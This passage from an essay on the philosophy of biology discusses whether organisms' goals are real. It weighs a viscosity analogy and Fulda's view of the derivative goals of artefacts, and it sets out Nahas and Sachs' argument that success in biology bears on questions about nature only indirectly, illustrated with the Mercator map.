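The comparison with viscosity works less well in two other respects. Laboratories that measure the viscosity of the same honey will get roughly the same number, but modellers can attribute very different goals to the same bacterium unless they first agree on which goals to allow. The comparison also doesn't show whether a goal belongs to the system or to its designer. A guided missile chasing a plane adjusts its path much as a cheetah does, so if patterns of behaviour are enough to make goals real,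 the missile's goal is as real as the cheetah's. Fulda regards the missile's goal as derivative because it comes from designers. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the goal's origin, whereas the viscosity of honey doesn't depend on who made it.

### Improving biology and understanding nature

Even if biologists can't do without goals, it doesn't obviously follow that goals are real. Nahas and Sachs argue in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?* that improving biology and understanding nature are separate problems that call for different standards.

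Biologists need ideas that they can turn into measurements and testable hypotheses, and they often simplify or distort what they study to get them. A model of goal-directed behaviour may be more useful if it leaves open whether the goals exist. Philosophers who want to know what nature is like need a true account, even if no laboratory could use it. Biologists might end up with several conflicting models of goal-directed behaviour, each suited to a different task, even if there is a single fact about purpose.

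Cusimano and Sterner's worry about constraints matters more by some of these standards than by others. A physiologist who uses closure of constraints to study how the body regulates blood sugar has little reason to worry that researchers with other interests might identify different constraints. Nahas and Sachs suggest that a loosely defined model may even be an advantage, since people can try it on unexpected cases. But this looseness is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to know whether a candle flame has a purpose.

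Nahas and Sachs accuse McShea and Babcock of ignoring this difference. Field theory treats a heat-seeking missile and a bacterium in the same way, which may be fine for measuring how persistently each approaches its target. But McShea and Babcock also conclude that the goals of organisms and artefacts are not really distinct. Their theory defines goals by a system's surroundings and leaves out what is inside it, so the theory's success can't show that what is inside makes no difference. Nahas and Sachs compare McShea and Babcock's conclusion to inferring from a Mercator map that Greenland is as big as Africa, when Africa is about 14 times larger.

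They claim that success in biology bears on philosophy only indirectly. The Mercator map shows how such indirect evidence can work. Sailors valued the map because a course with a constant compass bearing appears on it as a straight line. Its success in navigation is excellent evidence that it shows directions correctly, but no evidence that it shows areas correctly, because sailors didn't rely on the areas. Similarly, if biologists used finalistic models to predict correctly how cells would repair kinds of damage new to those cells, we would have good reason to think that cells can reach the same outcome by many routes, because the predictions would depend on that ability, but not on whether the outcome was the cell's own end.
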